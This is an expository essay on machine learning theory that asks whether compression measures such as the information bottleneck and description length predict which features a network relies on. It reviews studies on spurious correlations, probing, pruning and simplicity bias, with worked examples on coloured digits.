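On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one version of the reversible network misclassified 24.7% of images. An ordinary ResNet-50 had the same error rate with one-seventh as many weights. A reversible version of roughly ordinary size misclassified 26.7%, against 25.2% for a comparable network with some irreversible steps. A network can therefore classify well without discarding any information before its last stage. Images of the same class still moved closer together and farther from other classes through the layers, so the network compressed them geometrically without losing information.

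Language models appear to have this property without being designed for it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that a standard transformer, the type of network behind current language models, almost surely gives different activations for any two different prompts. The activations depend so smoothly on the weights that a randomly initialised network has zero probability of giving two prompts identical activations, and a finite amount of gradient descent cannot make them identical. The researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same final activations in any model they tested. They then wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt by trying one candidate word or word fragment after another until the activations match. It reconstructed all 100 test prompts exactly from one layer of GPT-2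 Small, although it needed that layer's activations at every position in the prompt.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that transformers are invertible only over the inputs that actual language produces, and can map different arbitrary inputs to the same representation. The strict claim of minimality still fails on actual language, which is the case that matters for it, because a layer that identifies the whole prompt also determines every irrelevant feature of it. But the proof also covers untrained networks, so it doesn't show which features training makes easier or harder to read.

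### The same representation with different reliance

In the Waterbirds data set, the task is to tell land birds from water birds, and 95% of the training birds appear against a matching background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on these pictures, and it scored 73.8% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced backgrounds. Even a network trained without any mismatched birds reached 94% on grey, though it scored only 38.4% on the worst combination.

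The networks had features for recognising the birds, but gave the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore froze the earlier layers and trained a new last layer on a small set in which all combinations of bird and background were equally common. They did the same for three other data sets.

| Task | Proxy feature | Worst-group accuracy before | Worst-group accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
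| Land bird or water bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mentions of identity groups | 55.6% | 70.1% |

Average accuracy fell by between 0.7 and 4.9 percentage points, because the proxies do help on typical examples.

The original and retrained networks have identical activations in every layer before the last. Any measurement of those activations alone, such as mutual information, cluster tightness or probe accuracy, therefore gives the same result for both networks, even though one relies on the background much more than the other.

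Special training methods seem to work largely by changing the last layer. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary training with a method that directly minimises the loss on the worst group. On Waterbirds, the special method scored 90.6% and ordinary training 68.8%. With the last layer retrained, the special method scored 90% and ordinary training 91.1%.

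These networks did not learn everything from the task, because they had already trained on ImageNet or on large collections of text. Izmailov and colleagues found that the choice of pretraining strongly affects how well the reliable features can be recovered. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained smaller networks from scratch on pictures with a simple digit in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. When the top half predicted the label perfectly, the networks ignored the bottom half and scored 0% on the worst group when the two halves disagreed. A new classifier trained on the frozen activations could still classify the bottom half well if it showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. When the top half matched the label only 99% or 95% of the time, a new classifier could classify all three kinds of image. The near-complete suppression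 that Hermann and Lampinen found may therefore occur only when the proxy is both highly predictive and much easier to learn than the competing feature.

Later work disputes how much retraining achieves. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried it on medical data and found that it can help the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to proxies. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, showed that it does not improve worst-group accuracy if the retraining set has the same imbalance as the original one. They had expected neural collapse to explain the benefit, because they thought the common combinations would pull each class's cluster towards themselves. But collapse did not seem to occur within the usual length of training on any of their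 four benchmarks, the same four as in the table. The networks that people fine-tune may therefore stop well short of even this geometric form of compression.

### Features the task never needed

A feature can also survive because the network inherited it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still identified the tense of new sentences from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, where chance was 50%. The accuracy was 82.9% for the same type of network trained on an equal amount of mixed-tense data.

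Much of that accuracy came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, probe accuracy for this type of network dropped from 82.5% to 61.4%. Training on the new task had not removed the information about tense, even though the task did not require it.

How strongly a layer encodes a feature is not a good guide to how much the network relies on it either. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to report an easy feature and a hard one at the same time, and reported both perfectly on new data. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5%. Ranking features by variance would therefore suggest that the network hardly used the hard feature, although half of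 its outputs depended on it. The gap in variance narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first, so part of it came from the order of learning. The original study, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), found similar differences between common and rare features.

### Unused evidence in large models

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The study asked two such models, each with about 7 billion weights, for the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs, and measured how often a model that answered wrongly had still encoded the right answer. Its probe converts the activations for the relevant part of the image into a ranking of words, and checks whether the correct word, such as "red", ranks above the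 alternatives.

By this measure, the evidence for the right answer was present in 84.4% of errors by one model, LLaVA, and 70.0% of errors by the other, Qwen. Because probes make mistakes, the researchers also calculated lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%, which rest on an assumption about how the probe responds to blurring or highlighting the object. They also increased the models' attention to the object. This corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found the evidence as when it had not, which suggests that the probe was detecting something the models could have used.

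*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tests ten models on pictures that conflict with common knowledge, such as a blue banana. In every model, probes could separate the colours shown from the usual ones almost perfectly about halfway to the layer where the model starts to favour the visual answer. But the strength of this encoding hardly predicted whether a model would answer from the picture, scoring 0.528 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

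In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), probes on the image-processing parts of six models distinguished altered images from originals with 72–79% accuracy, while the models' answers rarely changed. This evidence is weaker because the 83 test cases were ones where a model had already shown little response to the image, and detecting that an image has changed is easier than extracting the detail needed to answer a question.

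Timing can explain some of these gaps. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, found that probes could read the evidence for the correct answer in the middle layers of three models, but swapping activations between runs changed the answer only in the final layers. Similarly, in the counting network in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, probes could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the middle layers of the position that feeds the output, but replacing that position's activations changed the answer only in the final layers. The earlier replacements may have failed because other positions were still sending information to that position, which would overwrite them.

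It is also useful for general-purpose models to keep information that a particular answer doesn't need. In the models that Veikherman and colleagues studied, the image comes before the question, and its activations cannot depend on anything that comes later. The same activations have to support answers to a question about the traffic light and to one about the car next to it. A representation can only be minimal relative to a task, and these models process the image before the task is known.

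### What partial suppression leaves of minimality

If a network's representation were minimal, probes would do no better than chance on features the label doesn't require, provided those features were unrelated to the label in the test images. Hermann and Lampinen's probes did better than chance on most such features, so the networks' representations were not minimal, even counting only the information a linear probe can read.

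The evidence supports a weaker claim, that training usually makes the features a network uses easier to decode and many of the others harder. It can make a complicated feature nearly impossible to decode if an easier one does the same job. An observer who already knows which features were decodable before training can therefore learn something from a large rise or fall. A single measurement after training is much less informative, because the feature may have been just as easy to decode from the random starting weights, or pretraining may have put it there.

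Decoding a feature from a network's activations with a probe does not show that the network relies on it. Reliance also depends on what the later layers do with those activations, and the probe replaces those layers with its own classifier. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a test by Elazar and colleagues that includes the later layers. They use a probe to find the directions in the activations that encode a feature, remove those directions, and measure how much the model's performance changes. This test can still miss a feature that the network encodes nonlinearly, because removing the directions that a linear probe finds may leave the rest of the encoding intact.

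## Would a minimal sufficient representation tell us which feature is used?

Suppose training did produce the representations that the information bottleneck describes. The coloured digits are simple enough for us to work out what those representations would tell us about whether a network relies on shape or colour.

### What the bottleneck predicts for the coloured digits

A layer could keep the shape, the colour, both or neither. If it keeps just one feature exactly, I(X;T) equals the entropy of that feature. Shape and colour each take two equally common values, so this is 1 bit for either one. Shape determines the label, so it gives 1 bit of information about the label. Colour predicts the wrong label one time in ten, which leaves h(0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label, where h(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. Colour therefore gives about 0.53 bits. If the layer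 keeps both features, I(X;T) is about 1.47 bits, because knowing the shape still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the colour.

| What the layer keeps | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | I(X;T) − βI(T;Y) | Value at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shape | 1 | 1 | 1 − β | −1 |
| Colour | 1 | 0.53 | 1 − 0.53β | −0.06 |
| Shape and colour | 1.47 | 1 | 1.47 − β | −0.53 |

Lower values are better, so keeping shape beats keeping colour by 0.47β for any positive β. When β is below 1, keeping nothing is better than either. A network whose layers kept only the colour would contradict the theory.

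But shape and colour take the same amount of information to encode, so the bottleneck favours shape only because it predicts the label better. We could have made the same forecast without the bottleneck, by assuming that networks use the most predictive feature. Compression adds only the prediction that the layer will drop colour instead of keeping it alongside shape. Hermann and Lampinen's results count against that, since they could still decode features that matched the label 90% of the time from networks that had a perfect feature available.

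The prediction that a network will rely more on the more predictive feature can also fail. The network trained on Hermann and Lampinen's bit strings relied more on the easy feature, which matched the label 80% of the time and gave 0.28 bits of information about it, than on the hard feature, which matched 90% of the time and gave 0.53 bits. Each feature takes 1 bit to encode, so the hard feature has the better score at every positive β.

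If colour matched the label perfectly, shape and colour would each take 1 bit to represent and provide 1 bit of information about the label, so the bottleneck would give no reason to expect one over the other. A forecast would be most useful here, because the training data can't show which feature the network is using.

### What mutual information leaves out

Mutual information depends only on how often values occur together, not on how hard it is to compute a feature from the pixels. Suppose someone encrypted the part of each image that shows the digit's shape, using one fixed key, and left the colour as it was. Encryption is reversible, so the encrypted shape would still contain 1 bit of information about the label, and every number in the table would stay the same. In practice, a network would be very unlikely to learn to decrypt the shape and would very probably use the colour.

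Smaller differences in difficulty also matter. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer ReLU network trained on data whose true labels are the XOR of two inputs, while a proxy feature is linearly related to the label. It proves that the proxy competes with the XOR during training and eventually suppresses it. An XOR and a single input bit can have the same entropy, but the network must combine two inputs to compute the XOR.

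### Different routes to the same representation

The bottleneck has a further problem when each input has only one correct label. In that case the label itself is a minimal sufficient representation, as Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, point out. The proof is short. Because I(X;T) is at least I(T;Y),

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y) ≥ (1 − β) I(T;Y)

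When β is 1 or more, the right-hand side is smallest when I(T;Y) is at its maximum, H(Y), the entropy of the label. The objective can therefore never go below (1 − β)H(Y). Setting T equal to the label reaches this value, because both mutual informations are then H(Y). Any one-to-one relabelling of the classes also reaches it.

If a layer holds only the label, the network could have computed it from the shape, or from the colour with corrections for the training images where the colour is wrong. Each training image would give the layer the same value either way, so measuring the layer on the training set couldn't show which feature the network used. This is a realistic worry because, as Kolchinsky and colleagues note, each image appears only once in most real training sets, which makes the label a function of the input even if some labels are mistakes.

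New images would reveal the memorised corrections, but so would an ordinary accuracy test. Mutual information would also not reveal that the colours had been reversed, because a feature that is wrong nine times in ten is as informative as one that is right nine times in ten. A layer that kept the colour would still carry 0.53 bits of information about the label when the network's accuracy had dropped to 10%.

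Compressing beyond the minimal sufficient representation doesn't produce more meaningful representations either. Kolchinsky and colleagues give an optimal representation that equals the label some of the time and a constant the rest of the time. Varying how often it equals the label covers every level of compression beyond the minimal sufficient one. They also trained a network on MNIST with a noisy two-unit layer and a modified objective that let them vary the compression. At one setting, the layer sorted the ten digits into three clusters: the 1s, the 7s, and everything else. Other runs at the same setting grouped the digits differently. These problems don't require perfectly clean labels, because the results hold approximately when the label is nearly a function of the input.

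So even if a layer were perfectly compressed, we could not tell from it which feature the network had computed it from. Compression during training could still influence which feature a network uses, and several groups have looked for this effect.

### Lower information when a shortcut is present

In *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information* (2022), Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues associate compression with more use of proxies. They trained models to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, and added a small white patch to the corner of every training image of an even digit. They used a theoretical ensemble of infinitely wide networks because they could compute an upper bound on the information that its output holds about the input.

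With the patch present, this bound rose early in training and then fell sharply. The loss on clean test images began to rise at about the time the bound began to fall. A map of the pixels that most affected the prediction confirmed that the network mainly used the patch. The information ended higher when only some of the even images had the patch, and it did not drop much when 80–90% of them had it. Similarly, with photographs of faces, the information ended lower when hair colour could be used to tell men from women than when it could not.

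These experiments involved changing the data and then observing the information, so they can't show that compression caused the network to use the patch. It seems more likely that the patch caused both the compression and the network's use of it. A patch that always looks the same lets the network give similar outputs for very different digits, which reduces the information in the output. The minimal sufficient representation also can't explain the difference, because stating whether a digit is odd or even takes about 1 bit with or without the patch.

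Low information needs a comparison to serve as a warning sign. Adnan and colleagues knew which data sets had the shortcut and could plot the two curves together. Someone with a single data set would not know whether the information was low because the network relied on a proxy or because the right feature was simple.

### Penalties that reduce reliance on a proxy

In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) changed the training objective to favour compression, which reduced reliance on proxies. They began with an example almost the same as the coloured digits, in which one binary feature determines the label and another usually agrees with it. Among representations that allow perfect classification, the one with the lowest entropy keeps only the feature that determines the label.

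Ordinary training has no such preference. Suppose a linear classifier codes shape and colour as +1 or −1 and computes the score shape + 0.5 × colour, where a positive score means label 1. On the training data the score always has the right sign, because colour cannot outweigh shape. If a test image of label 1 has the wrong colour and is three times as vivid, its colour value is −3, so the score is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the classifier mislabels the image. The weight on colour caused no training errors, so minimising training error would not have removed it.

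The usual remedy is an invariance constraint, which requires training data from several sources where the proxy's reliability differs. It accepts only representations for which a single classifier is best in every source. But the classifier above is perfect in every source, so it satisfies the constraint. Ahuja and colleagues therefore add a bottleneck constraint that selects the classifier whose output has the lowest entropy. Colour is partly independent of shape, so any weight on it adds entropy to the output. They prove that, for linear classifiers, the added constraint removes reliance on the proxy. The proof assumes that the true features contain all the information about the label and stay within the range of values seen in training.

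The bottleneck can favour the proxy if the true features lack some of the information about the label. In an example from Ahuja and colleagues, the label is the XOR of two bits, with occasional errors, and the proxy copies the label with fewer errors. They argue that the bottleneck would rule out the two bits because the pair has more entropy than the proxy. But a layer could compute the XOR and pass on only that bit, which has the same entropy as the proxy. The bottleneck would still favour the proxy because it predicts the label better. In this case, only the invariance constraint identifies the true features.

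Their experiments mostly follow this pattern. The table gives accuracy on test data where the proxy no longer works as it did in training.

| Data | Ordinary training | Bottleneck only | Invariance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, correct labels | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Coloured digits, a quarter of labels corrupted | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Terra Incognita (wild animals in new locations) | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
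| COCO (everyday objects) | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

The experiments penalised variance rather than entropy, which is hard to optimise directly. Among continuous variables with a given variance, a Gaussian has the most entropy, so limiting the variance limits the entropy. But halving every activation cuts the variance to a quarter without losing any information, so the accuracy gains may come from keeping activations small rather than from removing information.

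The variance penalty can also make training remove the proxy's weight faster. In the two-feature example, gradient descent eventually removes this weight and reaches the same solution with or without the penalty, but without it the process is very slow. For a proxy that matches the label 90% of the time, Ahuja and colleagues calculate that the penalty can bring the proxy's weight below 0.1% of the true feature's weight when ordinary training still has it at 9% or more. If training stops at a normal point, a network trained with the penalty could therefore rely on the proxy much less.

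### Large learning rates

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, without penalising anything. They found that larger steps made networks both less reliant on proxies and easier to compress. This held for coloured digits, artificial strings of bits, and photographs of faces and birds, and across several types of network.

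They use "compressibility" mainly to mean how much of its accuracy a network keeps when they delete part of it. They also measured how closely a small fraction of a layer's activations could approximate the whole layer, but neither measure is mutual information.

Their explanation for the reduced reliance doesn't involve compression. Early in training, networks tend to follow the easy proxy, so they are wrong about the examples where it fails. Large steps make the network's outputs grow quickly, which makes it very confident in these wrong answers. The standard loss for an example is −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct label, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. In the coloured digits, a network that gives 90% probability to the label suggested by colour gets 71% of its loss from the tenth of the images whose colour doesn't match their label. At 99.9% confidence,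 nearly all the loss comes from them. The gradient then comes mostly from the images where colour fails, and it pushes the network away from using colour.

In their experiments, accuracy on data without the proxy correlation closely tracked the largest share of the loss that came from mismatched examples. This supports their explanation and suggests that the learning rate is a common cause of robustness and compressibility. It gives no reason to expect that compressing a network in some other way would make it more robust.

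### Do pruned networks lean more on proxies?

Pruning compresses a network directly by setting many of its weights to zero. It often barely changes overall accuracy, but researchers have worried that this comes at the expense of accuracy on unusual examples. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) pruned 95% of the weights of a network that detects blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the rate at which men were wrongly classified as blond rose by 49.5%, compared with 6.3% for women. Blond men made up less than 1% of the training images.

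The direction of these errors does not fit greater reliance on gender. A network that relied more on the rule "men are not blond" would have wrongly called fewer men blond and missed fewer blond women. After pruning, however, the share of blond women missed rose from 19% to about 27%. The experiment shows that pruning distributes new errors unevenly, which is a different problem from relying more on a proxy.

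Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, ran a more direct test with the same collection of photographs. They introduced a proxy themselves, either a small yellow square or conversion to greyscale, and made it much more common in training images that had the attribute the network was trained to detect. In the test images the proxy was unrelated to the attribute, so they could measure how much it skewed the predictions. It skewed them substantially in all the networks, and only slightly more in the heavily pruned ones.

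They also measured how much networks exaggerated existing correlations, such as the one between gender and wavy hair. In networks that predicted 40 attributes at once, the exaggeration barely grew until pruning had removed 90–95% of the weights, and then grew more clearly. Training networks on a single attribute instead increased the exaggeration about as much as the heaviest pruning did, and pruning those networks had very little further effect.

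The effect looks larger in language models. In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) pruned BERT while training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With 60% of the weights removed, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.4% on ordinary examples. It fell from 59.8% to 52.8% on HANS, a test set that penalises common shortcuts and on which guessing would score 50%. The pruned models may have kept the shortcuts and lost some of their ability to do anything harder. But compression may not be essential to this, since a smaller, uncompressed model that the team trained from scratch scored 52.2% on HANS.

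Compression can also have the opposite effect. *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?* (Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto, 2024) tested 18 ways of compressing BERT, including pruning, storing weights less precisely, and training smaller models to imitate larger ones. On sentence pairs and court opinions, most compressed models did worse than the original on their worst-performing group. On toxic comments, most did better, even one with only 4 million weights. Gee and colleagues suggest that the full model overfits the comments and that a smaller one has less capacity to do so. Models of equal size also gave different results, so the number of weights alone does not determine how compression affects the worst-performing group.

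It may matter more which parts of the network are removed. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) took ordinary networks that relied on proxies and learned which units to delete, leaving the remaining weights unchanged. Their objective gave extra weight to examples where the proxy fails and penalised any information about the proxy in the final representation. The resulting smaller networks relied less on the proxy. The method only works if the proxy is known in advance, and the extra weight on examples where it fails may account for part of the improvement.

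Removing parts of the input gives similarly mixed results. Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after blanking out each image's background and discarding half of its patches. They used the same compression budget for each data set. Relative to the full model, accuracy on the worst group rose by 25.6% on Waterbirds, but fell by 39.7% on MetaShifts, another data set with misleading backgrounds, and by 70% on ImageNet-9, where the backgrounds are often swapped at random.

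### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

These results conflict mainly because the studies compress different things. A single remaining weight can pass a digit's colour to the next layer with full precision, so a network with 95% of its weights removed may hold as much information about its input as before. An unpruned network can also have an output that takes only two values, which carries at most one bit about the input. Pruning experiments are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if I(X;T) fell, and reducing a layer's variance need not make the network easier to prune.

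The studies also change things other than compression. Adding a patch gives the network an easier feature, pruning reduces what it can compute, and a larger learning rate changes which examples dominate the gradient. Any of these could change which feature the network uses, even if compression had no effect.

To isolate compression, one could train networks on the coloured digits, adding noise to one layer so that I(X;T) is finite, and vary only a penalty on I(X;T). The networks would share an architecture, starting weights and order of training images, and training would stop at the same loss. Recolouring test images would then show how much each network relied on colour. If the bottleneck determines which feature a network uses, a stronger penalty should reduce reliance on colour when colour matches the label 90% of the time, even if the shapes are hard to recognise. When colour always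 matches the label, the penalty should have no consistent effect.

The experiment would need a second version in which shape is easy to extract and colour is faint. If the networks relied on the easier feature in both versions at every penalty strength, availability would be the better predictor. The noise could make a faint feature harder to learn, so the experimenters would also have to train networks on shape alone and colour alone at each strength to check that the penalty had not changed which feature was easier.

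## Does the shortest description of the data predict which feature is used?

The bottleneck penalises shape and colour equally, because either takes 1 bit to state once a layer has computed it. Description length also includes the length of the rule that computes the feature, so it can be shorter for colour when colour is easier to compute.

### Sending labels to someone who has the images

Suppose Alice and Bob both have the same N coloured digits, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a rule that assigns probabilities to the labels, a label with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Without a rule, each label has probability ½ and takes 1 bit. The colour rule gives probability 0.9 to the label that the colour suggests, so a label takes 0.15 bits when the colour is right and 3.32 bits when it is wrong. If the colour is right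 for 90% of the digits, Alice needs an average of 0.469 bits per label to tell Bob which digits are exceptions.

Bob may not have the rule, however. In a *two-part code*, Alice first sends the rule and then sends the labels with its help, so the total cost is

L(rule) + Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where L(rule) is the number of bits needed to state the rule. The minimum description length principle is to choose the rule with the smallest total. A longer rule is worth sending only if it saves more bits on the labels than it adds.

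Sending a neural network's rule by sending all its weights is very wasteful. A million weights at 32 bits each would take 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as it takes to send the training labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with no model at all. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compared several codes on CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

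| Method | MNIST labels (thousands of bits) | CIFAR-10 labels (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 166 |
| Send all the weights | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Send compressed weights | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

A network looks far more complicated than the data it fits when measured by the length of the code needed to send its weights, even though that length excludes the labels. The prequential code gives a much shorter description because it never sends the weights.

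### Prequential coding, step by step

Alice and Bob start with identical untrained networks and agree on everything that affects training, including the random numbers. Alice sends a first block of labels at 1 bit each. Both train on those labels and get identical networks. Alice uses her network's predictions to encode the next block, and Bob decodes it with his copy. They train again on all the labels sent so far and continue block by block until Bob has every label. He can then train the same final network that Alice has.

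The early labels are expensive because the network has not yet learned the rule. Suppose that, when colour is the only useful feature, the first 60 labels cost 1 bit each, the next 60 cost 0.75 bits, the next 40 cost 0.5 bits, and all later ones cost 0.469 bits. If Bob had had the final network from the start, every label would have cost 0.469 bits. The excess is

60 × 0.531 + 60 × 0.281 + 40 × 0.031 ≈ 50 bits

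Bob lacked only the final network, so these 50 bits are an estimate of how many bits it took to convey the rule. A rule therefore has a short description under a given network if that network needs few examples to learn it.

Yang and colleagues point out that this reasoning is informal, since every bit encodes a label and none directly encodes a weight. They prove that the expected excess is at least the description length of the trained weights, under a code suited to the weights that the training procedure tends to produce. The proof requires that the network fit its training labels well and that its weights not come close to determining those labels. Severe underfitting or strong memorisation can break this condition, and there is no direct way to check it for a real network.

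The estimate also depends on how one measures the final network's loss. Yang and colleagues use its loss on the training labels, while *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses its loss on new examples. If a network follows colour and memorises the exceptions, its training loss is close to zero, so the first method counts the exceptions as part of the rule and gives about 50 + 0.469N bits. The second method gives about 50 bits, provided that memorising the exceptions has not worsened the network's predictions on new images. With random labels, which contain no rule to learn, the second method gives roughly zero however thoroughly the network memorises them.

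Both versions depend on the training procedure. Blier and Ollivier found that a large network can overfit its first few examples and then predict the next ones worse than chance. One of their networks needed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images before its total code length fell below that of using no model, although it had been encoding each new label in fewer bits than the no-model code since about the thousandth. The extra bits used on early labels inflate the estimated length of the rule. Donoway and colleagues also note that their measure shows how much a network's predictions improved, but not how the network improved them. Comparing colour with shape therefore requires measuring each rule separately.

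### When a longer rule pays for itself

If a rule takes L bits to state and leaves a cost of c bits per label, the total for N examples is L + cN. Shape gives the shorter description when

L(shape) + c(shape) × N < L(colour) + c(colour) × N

which rearranges to

N > (L(shape) − L(colour)) / (c(colour) − c(shape))

A network that minimises description length should therefore switch from the simpler feature to the more complex one once the number of examples, N, exceeds the difference in rule length divided by the difference in bits needed to encode each label. Suppose the colour rule takes 50 bits and the shape rule takes 500. If each label takes a further 0.469 bits to encode with the colour rule and none with the shape rule, the network should switch at 450 / 0.469 ≈ 960 examples.

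| Training examples | No rule (bits) | Colour (bits) | Shape (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | **50** | 73 | 500 |
| 500 | 500 | **285** | 500 |
| 960 | 960 | 500 | 500 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,395 | **500** |

With only 50 examples, even the colour rule costs more than it saves.

A more reliable proxy delays the switch. If colour matched the label 99% of the time, it would leave only 0.081 bits per label to encode, and shape would give the shorter description only after about 5,600 examples. If colour always matched, it would give the shorter description for any amount of data, because the shape rule is longer. Description length therefore predicts that the network will use colour in that case, whereas the bottleneck makes no prediction.

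### An earlier test with ambiguous examples

Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What They Do When in Doubt*, used description length to compare rules that fit the training data equally well. They studied sequence-to-sequence networks, which turn one string of symbols into another. In one task, the only training example turned 40 copies of the letter a into 40 copies of b. A network could have learned to count the a's, or to produce 40 b's whatever the input. They tested it on inputs of other lengths to see which rule it had learned.

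They computed the prequential code length of the training example together with new examples that followed one rule or the other. For an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time, the new examples took about 0.01 bits to encode under the counting rule and 141 bits under the fixed-output rule. The LSTM followed the counting rule in all 100 training runs. Transformers and convolutional networks had shorter codes for the fixed-output rule, and over 90% of their runs followed it. Which of the two rules is simpler therefore depends on the type of network.

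The code length also showed weaker preferences. When the training example had only 10 letters, no LSTM run followed either rule perfectly, but the fixed-output rule had the shorter code, at 70 bits against 127. Kharitonov and Chaabouni concluded that a network trained on ambiguous data is more likely to follow the rule with the shorter description.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem that description length can forecast which feature a network will use. The original training data was always sent first, so the network that encoded the new examples had already learned some way of extending the pattern. If it had learned to count, examples that followed the counting rule were bound to take few bits to encode. The measure is very sensitive to a network's preference, but it partly detects that preference in the trained network instead of predicting it beforehand.

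### Forecasting when a network will switch

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, avoided this problem by measuring each rule on data where the competing features were useless. They then predicted what networks would do when all the features were available.

The images were handwritten digits, labelled by whether the digit was below 5. They were split into two groups, called environments. In one environment, digits below 5 were green and the rest were red, and in the other the colours were reversed. Some images also had a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels along the right edge. Each environment had its own bank of random watermark patterns, so the watermark identified the environment but, without the colour, gave no information about the label. To use the watermark, a network had to memorise which patterns belonged to which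 environment and combine that with the colour.

They set up two contests:

| | Simple proxy against shape | Shape against complex proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | Right 75% of the time | No use |
| Shape | Always right | Right 85% of the time |
| Watermark and colour together | No watermark | Always right, with 100 patterns to memorise |

To estimate the length of a rule, Marty and colleagues shuffled the features that the rule doesn't use, so that a network could learn nothing from them. They trained new networks on larger and larger samples of this data, used each one to encode the next block of labels, and added up the excess loss. They then measured the code length per label by testing these networks on images with all the original features.

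The forecasts also allowed for partly learned rules. In the invented colour example, the network trained on the first 60 labels has a loss of 0.75 bits per label. The excess over that loss up to that point is 60 × 0.25 = 15 bits, so this rough version of the colour rule has a total description length of 15 + 0.75N bits. This is shorter than the finished rule's total until there are about 125 examples. For each training set size, the forecast was the rule, rough or finished, with the lowest total.

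Marty and colleagues then trained networks on the data with every feature intact. The networks were small multilayer perceptrons with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and no built-in structure for processing images. To measure reliance on a feature, they shuffled it across the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. They counted a network as having switched when shuffling the new feature lowered accuracy more than shuffling the old one.

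In the first contest, networks trained on few examples relied on colour, and networks trained on more relied on shape. In the second, reliance on shape rose and then fell as the networks began to use the watermark together with the colour. Both switches happened at about the predicted training set size, but they were gradual, whereas the theory predicts a sudden jump.

The researchers repeated the comparison while varying how reliable the colour was, how often the label disagreed with the shape, and how many watermark patterns there were. The correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. The predicted values were also close to the observed ones, which the correlation alone does not show, because it would be just as high if every prediction were wrong by the same factor.

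The paper contradicts itself about how the number of patterns affects the switch to the watermark. The text says that a larger bank of patterns delays the switch, while a figure caption says that it makes the switch happen earlier. The text matches the theory, since more patterns make a longer rule, and a longer rule needs more examples before it shortens the total description.

### More data can remove one proxy and bring in another

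More training data reduced reliance on the simple proxy but increased reliance on the complex one. Marty and colleagues therefore describe a range of dataset sizes large enough to make shape worth learning but too small to justify memorising watermarks. Limiting the data to this range could make a network more robust.

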